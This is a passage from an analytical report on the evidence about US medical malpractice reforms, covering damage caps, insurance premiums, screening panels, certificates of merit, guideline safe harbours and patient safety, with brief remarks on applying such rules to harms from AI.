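A cap's full effect takes years to appear in payment data, because most caps apply only to injuries or lawsuits after the law takes effect, and insurers keep paying older claims long after that. In a hypothetical example, a cap cuts every payment it covers by 40%, but it covers none of the payments made in the first year, 10% in the second, 30% in the third, 60% in the fourth and 90% in the fifth. It covers 38% of payments on average over the five years, so a study that simply compared payments before and after the law would find a fall of about 15%.

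Paik, Black and Hyman (2013), in *The Receding Tide of Medical Malpractice Litigation*, allowed for this delay by letting the effect of caps adopted in the 1990s and 2000s build up gradually. Earlier studies had found weak and mixed evidence on whether caps reduced the number of paid claims. With the gradual effect included, they found strong evidence that caps reduced both the rate of paid claims and the payment per claim.

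In a companion article, Paik and colleagues report that the number of paid claims per doctor fell across the country for 20 years, and by 2012 was less than half its 1992 level. The total paid out per doctor was 48% lower than in 1992. By 2012, 31 states had caps on noneconomic or total damages. The caps adopted between 2003 and 2006 contributed to the decline, but there were also large declines in states that had no cap. Payments under $50,000 fell throughout the period, while larger ones fell only from 2001. One possible reason is that small cases became too expensive for lawyers to bring, which would have happened with or without a cap.

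This national decline makes it hard to interpret reports from any single state, including Texas, the most famous case. In 2003 the Texas legislature capped noneconomic damages at $250,000 in most malpractice cases, and voters approved a supporting constitutional amendment that made the cap much harder to challenge in court. *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians* reports that in one surgical practice the risk of a lawsuit fell fivefold and premiums fell by 55%. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* reports a similar drop in lawsuits, from 40 to 8 per 100,000 procedures, possibly at the same practice.

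Neither figure has a comparison group. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, and if the follow-up was short, some patients injured after the reform had not yet had time to sue. But a halving over 20 years cannot account for a fivefold drop within a few years, so the cap probably caused much of the drop in that practice.

According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, lawsuits against obstetricians covered by Mississippi's main doctors' insurer averaged 60 a year in 2000–2002, 20 a year while the state was introducing a $500,000 cap, and 15 a year from 2005 to 2009. These figures have the same weakness, because the "before" period covers only three years of an insurance crisis, when claims may have been unusually high.

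### Which patients lose their claims

Caps remove some kinds of claims more than others, because lawyers choose cases by what they expect to earn. For example, two patients might each have lost $1 million. One is a retired woman left in constant pain by a surgical error, with $100,000 in economic losses, mostly for care, and $900,000 in noneconomic losses. The other is an engineer who can no longer work, with $900,000 in economic losses and $100,000 in noneconomic losses. Each has a 30% chance of winning. The lawyer takes a third of any award and must spend $80,000 per case on experts and preparation.

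Without a cap, each case is worth $100,000 to the lawyer on average (a 30% fee on a one-in-three chance of $1 million), so the lawyer takes both. If the state caps noneconomic damages at $250,000, the engineer's case is unaffected because his noneconomic loss is below the cap. The retired woman can now recover at most $350,000, so her case is worth $35,000 to the lawyer, who declines it because it costs $80,000 to bring. Even if the lawyer could recover the $80,000 from the award after a win, her case would bring in less than it costs on average.

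A stronger case would not help her much, because with a recoverable loss of $350,000 she would need about a 69% chance of winning for a lawyer to break even. At the original 30% chance of winning, a patient needs $800,000 in recoverable losses to find a lawyer, so under the cap at least $550,000 of that must be economic. Whether a patient can bring a claim under the cap therefore depends far more on her income and care costs than on how careless the doctor was.

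The cap weakens deterrence for the retired woman's doctor by more than its size suggests. Before the cap, a claim from her would have cost $300,000 on average. With the cap it would cost $105,000, but she cannot find a lawyer to bring it, so the doctor pays nothing. For patients like her, the cap has the same effect as immunity from suit. A surgeon who operates on people of all ages still has a reason to be careful, because the next patient may be an engineer with large lost earnings to claim. A nursing home has less reason, because few of its residents have such earnings to lose.

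In Studdert and colleagues' Colorado data, older patients and those on public insurance were already much less likely to file a claim after a negligent injury. A cap on noneconomic damages widens that gap. If legislators applied the same cap to harms caused by AI, it would also widen the gap among people injured by AI systems.

### Smaller payments

Avraham used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register to which insurers must report malpractice payments. He took 105,944 settlements for injuries that happened between 1991 and 1998 and matched each one to the law that governed it. He tested six reforms:

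- caps on noneconomic damages;
- caps on punitive damages;
- stricter proof for punitive damages;
- limits on joint and several liability;
- rules letting juries hear about the patient's other insurance;
- payment by instalments.

Caps on noneconomic damages were the only reform that reduced both the number of payments and their average size. Limits on joint and several liability reduced the number of payments. Instalment rules reduced the average size, but this effect disappeared when Avraham tested all the reforms together. The average settlement fell by as much as 55%.

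Caps had only a weakly significant effect on the total paid out in a year, even though both the number of payments and their average size fell. This is most likely due to a lack of data. Avraham could estimate average payments from more than 100,000 cases, but he had only a few hundred yearly state totals, and one very large settlement can change a small state's total considerably. If lawyers were holding back cases in the hope that a court would strike the cap down, as he suspected, the caps saved less than the fall in average settlements implies.

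Sharkey (2005) reached a different conclusion using trial verdicts from 1992, 1996 and 2001 in 22 states. She found that caps on noneconomic damages had no statistically significant effect on total compensation. She attributes this to a "crossover" effect, in which a cap on money for pain leads lawyers to put more effort into proving economic losses and juries to award more for them. For example, a lawyer can hire an economist to price the housework an injured parent can no longer do.

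The fee example suggests another explanation. Suppose that before the cap half of all winning patients were like the retired woman and half were like the engineer, and that each received $1 million. If lawyers bring only the engineers' cases after the cap, the average award is still $1 million and a study of verdicts would find no effect, although half the victims now get nothing. Sharkey's result could come from either process or from both. The difference matters to patients, because under a crossover they still receive their money.

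Because more than 90% of malpractice cases settle, Avraham's result is better evidence of what insurers pay. Paik and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, and both findings rest on large national data.

Even without a cap, patients rarely collect the full value of a very large claim. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) found that in Texas the limit on the doctor's insurance policy often worked as a cap, both at trial and in settlements. Doctors seldom paid anything themselves, and those with the standard $1 million of cover faced almost no personal risk. A patient with a $3 million injury might therefore receive $1 million with or without a legal cap. Among doctors with paid claims, the amount of cover also fell substantially after adjusting for inflation, which may explain part of the fall in payments in states without caps.

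### Why premiums do not simply follow claims

Insurers collect a malpractice premium years before they pay the claims it covers, and invest the money in the meantime. If an insurer expects to pay $100 in five years and earns 6% a year, it needs $75 today. If it earns 3%, it needs $86. Such a fall in interest rates would raise the price by about 15% with no change in the number of injuries, claims or awards.

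Insurers must also set aside reserves for claims they have not yet paid, and must judge how large those reserves should be. When an insurer raises its estimate of what old claims will cost, it records a loss that year and may raise prices, even if its payouts have not increased. Black and colleagues note that these estimates have historically risen and fallen with premiums, and that they can change far more than actual payments do.

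Both effects complicate the research. Interest rates are the same in every state, so comparing states in the same years largely removes their effect. Reserves are harder to deal with because several studies measure insurers' "incurred losses", which include changes in reserves. An insurer that expects a new cap to save it money can lower its reserves at once, so measured losses fall before any patient has received a smaller payment.

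### What happened to premiums

Older evidence suggests that caps lower premiums. Courtemanche and Garuccio list Thorpe (2004) and Kilgore and colleagues (2006) among the causal studies that found lower premiums. Kilgore's team followed states from 1991 to 2004, using the premiums for internists, general surgeons and obstetricians that insurers report each year to *Medical Liability Monitor*, a trade publication. After accounting for insurers' investment returns, they found that premiums were 17–25% lower after a cap, depending on the specialty.

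Two later studies compared premiums with losses. Grace and Leverty studied 1985 to 2005 and found that losses fell substantially after reform but premiums fell much less. Born and Karl found the same pattern for the caps of the 2000s. Insurers became more profitable in both studies.

Black and colleagues used the same *Medical Liability Monitor* prices as Kilgore's team, but followed them to 2017 and compared them with what insurers paid in settlements, awards and lawyers' fees. They divided the average premium per doctor by this cost. The ratio is normally well above one because premiums must also cover administration, and because two of the three specialties in the price data are riskier than average while the costs are for all doctors. In a competitive market the ratio should stay fairly steady, but it did not.

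| States | Premium divided by cost, 1999–2001 | 2015–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.30 | 4.56 | +98% |
| Cap adopted before the 1990s data begin | 3.61 | 5.90 | +63% |
| Cap adopted in the early 2000s | 2.73 | 8.49 | +211% |
| Texas alone | 2.48 | 12.29 | +396% |

The ratio of premiums to costs rose everywhere, but it rose most in the states that had just adopted caps. In Texas it rose almost fivefold. If premiums there stayed level, costs must have fallen by almost four-fifths, and if premiums fell, as the surgeons reported, costs must have fallen further. So premiums may have fallen after the Texas cap while insurers kept most of the saving.

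The final version, *Some Puzzles in Medical Malpractice Insurance Pricing* (Black, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), went further. Compared with other states, states that adopted caps had lower insurer costs but higher premiums, and their premiums showed no meaningful decline over the next ten years. Across all states, a 10% fall in insurers' costs lowered premiums by only about 4% in the long run. Competition should have prevented this, but states with more insurers did not have lower prices. Black and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation.

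This result should be treated with caution because the ratio had begun to rise two years before the states adopted their caps, so the caps cannot have caused all of the rise. More plausibly, legislators acted because premiums were soaring. Deng and Zanjani's work on the timing of reforms raises the same problem for difference-in-differences. If premiums were already climbing faster in those states, they might have climbed further without the caps.

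The second reason is that the *Medical Liability Monitor* figures are list prices, which leave out discounts and dividends. Doctors own many malpractice insurers, and these companies can return profits to policyholders without changing the list price. After Mississippi adopted its cap, the state's main insurer lowered premiums and also gave doctors refunds. If insurers in new-cap states paid many such refunds, Black and colleagues overstated what insurers kept. But the refunds would have had to be enormous to bring a ratio of 8.49 down to the level of the other states.

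Third, the costs are averages for all doctors, but the premiums are for three specialties. If claims fell much faster among, say, dermatologists than among surgeons, the ratio of premiums to costs would rise even if no insurer was overcharging.

Mizushima, Whaley and Yu (2025), in *The Repeal of Noneconomic Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Insurance Premiums*, found that premiums rise after a state loses its cap. According to a summary of the paper by the American Medical Association, which campaigns for caps, premiums rose by 20–23% for obstetricians and general surgeons and by 16% for internists after Illinois and Georgia lost their caps, while adopting a cap lowers premiums by about 6–13%.

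The AMA reasonably presents this as a warning against repeal. But the asymmetry would also arise if insurers pass on higher costs faster than lower ones, as Black and colleagues describe. On these numbers, a doctor paying $100,000 in premiums would pay perhaps $90,000 after a cap, then about $109,000 once a court struck it down.

Studies disagree about whether doctors' premiums fell after a cap, and the effect may differ from state to state. Grace and Leverty, and Born and Karl, used the figures that insurers report to the state regulators' national association, while Black and colleagues used list prices and records of actual payments. All three studies nevertheless found that insurers' costs fell by more than premiums did. Hospitals that insure themselves keep whatever a cap saves, as would a large AI developer that paid its own claims. A start-up that had to buy insurance would depend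 on its insurer to pass the savings on.

### The current rise in premiums

Premiums are rising again. *For the seventh consecutive year, medical liability premiums continue to rise*, written for the AMA by its lead economist (Hardiman 2026), gives the share of premiums in the *Medical Liability Monitor* survey that rose from the previous year. It was 13.7% in 2018, 49.8% in 2024 and 39.9% in 2025. Pennsylvania was the worst affected state in 2025, when 92.2% of its reported premiums rose, one by 29.6%. This is not yet a crisis like that of the early 2000s. In 2004, 82.1% of premiums rose, and the increases were larger.

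Lawsuits against doctors have not increased. *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians* (Hardiman, 2026) found that 1.8% of doctors surveyed in 2024 said a patient had sued them in the previous year, down from 2.3% in 2016. Older studies put the figure at 5% in 2007–2008 and 7.4% a year between 1991 and 2005. The size of the fall is uncertain because the sources differ and the oldest figure comes from a single insurer. There is little doubt that the rate fell, though, since Paik and colleagues also found a decline in payment records.

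Insurers attribute the combination of fewer claims and rising premiums to larger payments. White, who has an interest in the question as president of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues in *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* that fewer claims cannot relieve the pressure on prices while the cost of each claim goes up. Insurers may be right, but they also blamed payouts when average premiums rose from $23,600 in 2000 to $45,000 in 2005, in 2016 dollars. Black and colleagues found that costs per doctor rose only modestly over those years and were falling by 2004.

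Hardiman credits caps with holding premiums down and cites Kilgore's and Mizushima's studies, but not the work of Black and colleagues. His example is California, which has long had a cap. One insurer there charged Los Angeles obstetricians $49,804 every year from 2016 to 2025, while the insurers he selected in Connecticut and Florida charged $159,537 and $243,988.

Comparing a few states at one moment cannot separate the effect of the cap from California's other differences, so changes over time are more informative. California raised its cap from $250,000 to $350,000 in January 2023, the first step towards $750,000. Average premiums in the state barely changed in 2022, rose by 11.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024, and did not change in 2025.

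Caps have not prevented increases elsewhere. Utah's supreme court upheld the state's cap in 2004, but Utah was one of 11 states where at least one premium rose by 10% or more in 2025. Three premiums rose that much there, out of only 12 reported.

### New state laws since 2025

Legislators have started restricting malpractice suits again, mainly because they fear losing obstetricians. Nayak (2026), in *As States Lose OB-GYNs, Some Look To Limit Medical Malpractice Risk*, counts at least four states that have done so since 2025. Few of the new laws are the kind that the studies found effective.

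In March 2026, New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, signed a law that caps punitive damages in malpractice cases at $15 million for large hospital systems, $6 million for locally owned hospitals and $1 million for independent providers, according to Becker's ASC Review's *3 new malpractice laws in 2026* (2026). The law also requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not." The American Medical Association supported the bill and provided grant funding, according to its article *New Mexico opens door for doctors with tort reforms, other fixes*.

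New Mexico's governor, Lujan Grisham, expects the state's malpractice bill to deliver quick results (Boyd 2026, *Governor signs medical malpractice bill, predicts it will deliver quick results*). Past evidence gives little support for that. Avraham tested both types of measure in the bill, a cap on punitive damages and a stricter standard of proof for them, and found that neither reduced the number of settlements or their average size. His data are from the 1990s, and a few very large punitive awards may worry insurers more today. Any effect would still take years to reach the claims that insurers pay.

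Utah's 2025 law protects doctors' income and personal assets from malpractice judgments, which may reassure them. But if Utah resembles Texas, where Silver and colleagues found that doctors rarely paid out of their own pockets, the law will change little about who pays or how much. The law also doesn't limit awards against hospital companies. In 2025 a judge ordered Steward Health Care, which had owned a hospital near Salt Lake City, to pay $951 million to the family of a girl born there with brain damage.

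Arkansas shortened the time limit for claims arising from childbirth to five years, while other claims involving children can be filed until the child turns 11, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *As states lose OB-GYNs, some — including Utah — look to limit medical malpractice* (2026). A deadline excludes families who don't understand in time what happened, and some parents learn only when their child is at school that the delivery may have caused a disability. Oklahoma has limited certain damages.

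Montana passed a law in 2025 that will double its cap by the end of the decade, according to IADC's *Civil Justice Response January 2026 Newsletter* (2026), which is written for defence lawyers. Virginia's legislature considered raising its cap in 2026 but kept it. Instead, it sent the governor a bill that would make self-insured hospitals disclose their litigation outcomes and financial exposure, according to St. Louis (2026), *Virginia’s med-mal damages cap remains in place pending review*. Those figures would let researchers see how much a cap saves self-insured hospitals, which the premium data cannot show.

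Two Ohio appeals courts have held the state's cap unconstitutional as applied to the patients in those cases, and in January 2026 the question looked likely to reach the state supreme court. Mizushima and colleagues found that premiums rose most when a state supreme court removed a cap, since such a ruling affects every case in the state.

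## Did screening panels, certificates of merit and safe harbours remove weak claims?

Roughly a third of malpractice claims involve no medical error, and insurers and juries already reject most of those, so screening out weak claims can save less than its supporters suppose. The evidence on these reforms is also much thinner than the evidence on caps on damages. Screening panels had no detectable effect on the number of claims. Certificates of merit probably reduced lawsuits, but nobody has shown that the lawsuits they prevented were mainly weak ones. Doctors have hardly ever used the safe harbours that legislators gave them for following guidelines.

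### How many claims are weak

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) made the best count of weak claims in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. They drew a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, and a doctor trained in the relevant specialty read each file, for 1.6 hours on average. The doctor decided whether treatment had injured the patient, then scored from 1 to 6 how strongly the evidence pointed to a medical error. The study counted a score of 4 or more as an error.

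In 37 claims (3%) the reviewers found no injury at all. Of the 1,404 claims with an injury they could judge, 515 (37%) involved no error. Patients received money in 28% of the claims without error and 73% of the claims with one. The average payment was also lower without an error, at $313,205 against $521,560. The chance of payment rose at every step of the reviewers' scale:

| Evidence that an error caused the injury | Share of claims paid |
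|---|---|
| 1: little or none | 19% |
| 2: slight to modest | 32% |
| 3: close call, less likely than not | 52% |
| 4: close call, more likely than not | 61% |
| 5: moderate to strong | 72% |
| 6: virtually certain | 84% |

The malpractice system paid one in five claims that had next to no evidence of error. That is a better record than its reputation suggests, but not an impressive one. Insurers fought the weak claims harder. Claims without error went to a verdict more than twice as often as claims with error (23% against 10%). Patients won only 9% of the verdicts on claims without error.

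The claims in the sample cost $449 million in payments and defence. Claims without error accounted for about 16% of that, some $45 million in payments and $28 million in defence costs. Excluding close calls, the figure is 13%. A screening process that stopped every claim without error, cost nothing to run and never turned away a valid claim would have saved these insurers at most about a sixth of their costs. For every dollar that patients received, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts, and claims that involved an error accounted for 78% of that overhead.

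A malpractice claim can be valid and still go unpaid. Of the 637 unpaid claims that Studdert's reviewers could classify, 236 (37%) involved an error that had injured the patient. The American Medical Association's *Medical Liability Reform* (2025) infers that most claims have no merit, because insurers' data show that patients dropped or courts dismissed 65% of the claims closed between 2016 and 2018. It also argues that the system "gets it wrong" about equally often in both directions, because 27% of claims with an error go unpaid and 28% of claims without one are paid. Those rates are similar, but more claims involve errors than don't, so 236 patients with valid claims got nothing while 151 without valid claims were paid.

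The AMA's argument about the cost of defence is better supported. Claims that patients dropped or courts dismissed cost an average of $30,439 each to defend in 2016–2018 and accounted for 37.6% of all defence spending. Carroll and Buddenbaum put the equivalent cost for their earlier claims at about $15,000 in 2008 dollars. Early and accurate screening could save some of this money.

The 37% could be too high or too low. Repeat reviews of the same file agreed reasonably well on error (kappa 0.63), but less well for missed or late diagnoses (0.42). Reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgement. Studdert and colleagues think this would have inflated the number of claims without error. However, the sample leaned towards teaching hospitals and severe injuries, and 56% of its claims led to payment, compared with roughly 30% in Carroll and Buddenbaum's national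 data, so weak claims may be more common elsewhere. Earlier studies found that 40% to 80% of claims were without merit, though several covered a single hospital, insurer or specialty, and some relied on the insurer's own opinion of whether it could defend the claim.

When nobody made an error, patients probably bring claims because they and their lawyers often cannot tell what happened until a claim forces the hospital to hand over records and answer questions. Studdert and colleagues also looked for signs that lawyers gamble on badly injured patients in doubtful cases, and did not find them. Claims with and without error involved injuries of about the same severity, to patients of about the same age, from the same kinds of treatment. Patients did file claims without error later than claims with error, an average of 2.2 years after the injury compared with 1.6. Any screening before the hospital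 hands over its records and answers questions has to judge the claim on less information than the study's reviewers had.

### A gate that tests merit and a gate that only adds cost

A good screening rule stops weak claims and lets strong ones through, but one that only raises the cost of every claim stops small claims, whatever their merit. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer takes a third of any award and spends $30,000 preparing a case. One patient has a 70% chance of winning $150,000, and another has a 10% chance of winning $1.5 million. The lawyer's average fee would be $35,000 from the first case and $50,000 from the second. Both exceed the preparation cost, so the lawyer takes both cases.

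Now the state requires an expert's statement before filing, at a cost of $10,000. The first patient's claim is strong, but it brings in $35,000 and now costs $40,000, so the lawyer drops it. The doctor who injured that patient, probably through carelessness, pays nothing. The lawyer keeps the second patient's weak claim if the expert will sign anything, and the rule stops it only if the expert is honest and refuses to support it.

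A reform that stops weak claims should increase the share of remaining claims that succeed. One that only makes claims more expensive to bring should raise the average payment, because small claims disappear, but there is no particular reason for it to change the success rate.

### Screening panels

By 1980, 26 states had screening panels, and 18 of them required patients to use one. Indiana created its panel system in 1975, and it is among the longest-lived. The patient first files a proposed complaint with the state's insurance department, and either side can then ask for a panel. A lawyer chairs the panel but does not vote. Each side picks one health care provider, and those two pick a third. The parties submit their evidence in writing, including medical records and sworn testimony. The three providers then give an opinion on whether the defendant met the standard of care and, if not,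 whether the failure contributed to the patient's harm. The law gives them 180 days after the last member is chosen.

The panel's opinion is not binding. A patient who loses before the panel can still go to court, but the jury may see the opinion, and either side can call the panel members as witnesses. Patients who want no more than $15,000 can skip the panel and its extra cost, though few lawyers would take a case that small anyway. For other patients, an unfavourable opinion may persuade them to give up, while a favourable one gives them three medical opinions that would otherwise be expensive and puts pressure on the insurer to settle.

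Indiana also caps total damages and has a state fund that pays the larger awards, so comparing its claims with another state's would not isolate the panel's effect. Researchers have had to compare many states at once. *Impact of State Tort Reforms* (1993), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gathers the studies that did so. Two of them looked at the number of claims per insured doctor, and neither found that panels had a significant effect. The economist Patricia Danzon (1986) used insurers' records from 49 states for 1975–1984. Zuckerman, Bovbjerg and Sloan (1990) extended the same records to 1986, with corrected figures from the largest insurer.

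Zuckerman and colleagues found that panels raised the average payment. They also found lower premiums for obstetricians in states with panels, but not for general practitioners or surgeons. A significant result in only one of three specialties is weak evidence of a real saving, especially since claims had not fallen.

A third study, by Sloan, Mergenhagen and Bovbjerg (1989), comes closest to testing whether panels removed weak claims. It covered about 1,700 closed claims in each of five years between 1975 and 1984. Panels had no significant effect on the chance that a claim would end in payment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stopped mainly weak claims. Mandatory panels again raised the average payment. Voluntary panels lowered it on one measure, but only eight states, many of them small, had such panels, and patients and doctors seldom used them.

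Payments were higher with panels but the success rate was not, which seems to fit a process that made claims more expensive to pursue. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that panels had discouraged the smaller claims. That should have reduced the number of claims, but neither Danzon nor Zuckerman could detect a fall, though it may have been too small to detect. Some defence lawyers offered another explanation, that preparing for the panel helped patients' lawyers build better cases. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

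The question also remains open because the studies mostly recorded panels as present or absent, so a panel whose opinion reached the jury might count the same as one whose opinion nobody saw. If a few designs worked and most did not, the average would hide the ones that worked. None of the studies measured delay, the most obvious drawback of adding a step to claims that already took five years from injury to resolution in Studdert's sample.

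Newer research has done little to fill this gap. Courtemanche and Garuccio's 2026 review has no category for panels, certificates of merit, pre-suit notice or guideline defences, so its conclusion that reforms other than caps have unclear effects does not rest on studies of these devices. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* covered research published from 2004 to 2015 and found only 14 evaluations, none of a panel or a certificate rule. The main comparisons of panels across states therefore date from a time when lawyers could still afford to bring many of the small claims that have since disappeared everywhere.

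In 2017 Kentucky's legislature required most malpractice patients to go before a panel much like Indiana's before they could sue, unless the panel failed to give an opinion within nine months. The family of a child with severe brain damage challenged the law. The state supreme court struck it down in November 2018 because Kentucky's constitution promises justice "without sale, denial or delay" and the law made patients wait for an opinion that did not decide their case. Indiana's supreme court had upheld its own panels in 1980. Kentucky's panels did not last long enough to show much about which claims they discouraged. The legislature replaced them in 2019 with a certificate of merit.

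### Certificates of merit and pre-suit notice

A certificate of merit moves the expense of hiring a medical expert to the start of the case. Nearly every malpractice patient who goes to trial needs an expert eventually, so the rule changes little for lawyers who would have hired one early. It affects those who file first and look for an expert later.

Tennessee seems to have had many weak claims. Malpractice cases there dropped sharply after the state introduced a certificate requirement and a 60-day notice period, according to Relias Media's *Tort reform yields sharp drop in med-mal for TN; could be temporary*. Sanders, a commentator quoted there, suspects that the certificate mattered more than the notice period. Lawyers who used to consult an expert well into a case now had to do so at the outset, and "started seeing the warts". Others who had brought only occasional malpractice suits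 stopped bringing them.

Filings can fall because lawyers consult a doctor, learn that a case is weak and drop it. They can also fall because lawyers who handle one case a year decide the paperwork is not worth it and stop taking cases, whether strong or weak, and their clients may not find anyone else. A fall in filings alone does not distinguish between these effects. It may also exaggerate the lasting effect, since lawyers have good reason to file cases before a new rule starts, which leaves unusually few filings in the following months.

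*How Affidavit of Merit Requirements* (2017), an *Arizona State Law Journal* article on Arizona's rule, weighs the savings to insurers against the claims lost. It concludes that the requirement keeps injured patients out of court and weakens deterrence. The argument is persuasive for small claims, because the expert's fee doesn't fall with the patient's losses, and for cases where only the hospital knows what went wrong, because an expert with incomplete records may decline to sign. How often either happens is unknown. Finding out would require a review like Studdert's, but of the claims that lawyers turned away, and insurers have no files on those.

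Pennsylvania is the most useful comparison because it adopted two rules at nearly the same time and later loosened one of them. The 2003 certificate rule requires a lawyer to certify, within 60 days of filing, that a qualified professional sees a reasonable probability of substandard care, or that the case needs no expert. The venue rule, adopted a little earlier, made patients sue in the county where they were treated. Before then, many patients treated elsewhere had sued in Philadelphia, where juries had a reputation for generosity.

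Malpractice filings in Pennsylvania fell from about 2,700 a year in 2000–2002 to about 1,700 in 2003, according to the state court system. They fell by more than half in Philadelphia, from about 1,200 to under 600, and by roughly a quarter in the rest of the state, from about 1,500 to about 1,100.

The fall outside Philadelphia is hard to attribute to the venue rule, which should have raised filings there by sending cases home to the other counties. The certificate is the likely cause, since it applied everywhere. If it also cut Philadelphia's filings by a quarter, it would have reduced them to about 900, and the venue rule would account for most of the remaining drop. This division is rough because some of the fall everywhere may reflect a rush to file in 2002 or the national decline in claims, and some cases driven out of Philadelphia may have gone unfiled because they were worth less before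 a suburban jury.

In January 2023 Pennsylvania's supreme court let patients sue in other counties again but kept the certificate requirement. Filings in Philadelphia rose, and so did premiums. By 2025 Hardiman recorded more widespread premium increases in Pennsylvania than in any other state. Premiums also rose in many other states, so the venue change cannot explain the whole increase. But the episode suggests that where patients could sue mattered a great deal to insurers even with a certificate rule in force, though venue has nothing to do with whether the doctor was careless.

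Pre-suit notice is even harder to assess. Its main purpose is to give the two sides time to exchange records and settle, so if it works, it should reduce lawsuits but not necessarily claims. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that some insurers may count a notice of intent to sue as a claim and others may wait for the lawsuit, so a notice law could change the claim statistics without changing anyone's behaviour.

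States also tend to adopt notice rules alongside other reforms. Michigan introduced a six-month waiting period in 1994 together with damage caps and new rules for expert witnesses. Claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals later fell after the hospitals began disclosing their errors, but the researchers who measured the fall acknowledged that the 1994 reforms might have contributed. No study discussed here isolates the effect of a waiting period.

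### Safe harbours for following guidelines

A safe harbour applies later than a screening panel or a certificate of merit. A patient can still file a claim, but a doctor who followed an approved guideline has a defence. In theory this discourages weak claims, because a lawyer can check the guideline before taking the case.

A safe harbour changes the result of a claim only if an approved guideline covers the treatment, the doctor followed it, and the patient would otherwise have won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guidelines cover a quarter of claims, that doctors complied in half of those, and that patients would have won a fifth of the cases where the doctor complied. The safe harbour would then change 2.5% of outcomes (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2). The assumed win rate is low because a doctor who followed a respected guideline already has a strong defence under ordinary negligence law.

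Maine was the first state to try a safe harbour. A 1990 law set up a pilot in which doctors in four specialties, including obstetrics and emergency medicine, could defend themselves by showing they had followed listed guidelines. Patients could not use a doctor's failure to follow the guidelines as evidence against the doctor, which made the scheme attractive to doctors. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that Maine's law, and similar ones in Minnesota and Vermont, would do little to reduce costs, because states would adopt few guidelines and those would apply to few claims. The prediction was right about Maine, where doctors almost never raised the defence over the rest of the decade.

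Kachalia and colleagues (2014) tested safe harbours on a broader range of cases. They reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims from Oregon and estimated that protecting doctors who followed guidelines would have changed the outcome in about 1% of them, or two or three claims. They concluded that the greater benefit might come from injuries avoided if more doctors followed the guidelines. Because the study was retrospective, it could not show whether a safe harbour would have led more doctors to follow guidelines or discouraged some patients from claiming.

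There is some evidence that the guidelines themselves help. Pegalis and Bal, whose work appears in the obstetrics review, reported that deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000 after the profession adopted safety measures. They gave no statistical test, and monitoring equipment improved over the same years. But doctors and their insurers had a reason to adopt such measures without any promise of immunity, because they could expect fewer injuries and so fewer claims.

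The Oregon result depends on the protection being tied to a standard of care, so it does not carry over to the RISE Act. The Act would protect an AI developer that published documents about its product, however the product performed, and many more claims would meet that condition.

Several states protect emergency-room doctors more strongly than a guideline defence would, by raising the standard that a patient must prove against them. Courtemanche and Garuccio report a study by Waxman and colleagues (2014) of three of these states, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina. Doctors there ordered no fewer scans after the change, and the average charge per visit fell only in Georgia. If fear of lawsuits had been driving the scans, such strong protection should have reduced them.

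## Did weaker liability lead to more injured patients?

Some kinds of non-fatal hospital injury probably became more common after five states capped malpractice damages in 2003–2005. Deaths did not clearly rise, and most other studies found no link between legal risk and the quality of care. These findings only weakly support the idea that lawsuits keep patients safe. They aren't good evidence against it either, because the laws changed doctors' incentives less than it might appear, and the studies could easily have missed a modest amount of harm. The largest improvements in care followed a change in what the law expected of doctors, rather than a change in how much they could lose for being careless.

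### Two reviews of the same research

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, looked for every study since 1990 that compared the legal risk doctors faced with the quality or safety of their care. They found 37, some of which appear in more than one row here:

| What the studies measured | Studies | No link with legal risk | Some evidence of a link |
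|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", did not go with better care.

Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages did not worsen patients' outcomes, but the results they list are mixed. Outside obstetrics, they describe eight results on caps from causal studies, of which two show better outcomes, four show no change and two show worse outcomes. Both favourable results concern deaths from accidents other than road accidents, which depend on much besides how carefully a hospital treats its patients. Without those two, four results show no change and two show harm. These results show that researchers usually could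 not detect harm from caps, but "no detrimental effects" is a stronger claim.

Sage and Underhill (2020) raised a different problem with the 2020 review in their accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of legal risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless treatment can raise all of these. If doctors in one state are more careless than those in another, their state will have more injuries, more claims and higher premiums, so a researcher comparing the two will find that high liability goes with bad care. If the higher liability also prevents some injuries, the two effects may cancel out and the researcher will report no link.

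New laws are a better test than claims or premiums, because a surgeon's carelessness doesn't lead legislators to cap damages. Sage and Underhill think that combining studies of legal changes, some of them minor, with studies of claims and premiums may have biased the review towards finding no effect. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, counts 18 studies of legal reforms among the 37. Eight of these looked only at births and one only at accidental deaths, which leaves nine on the rest of medicine.

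### More injuries in five states

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), in which Zabinski and Black measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators. A federal agency developed these indicators to search hospital discharge records for preventable complications, such as severe bedsores or instruments left inside patients after surgery.

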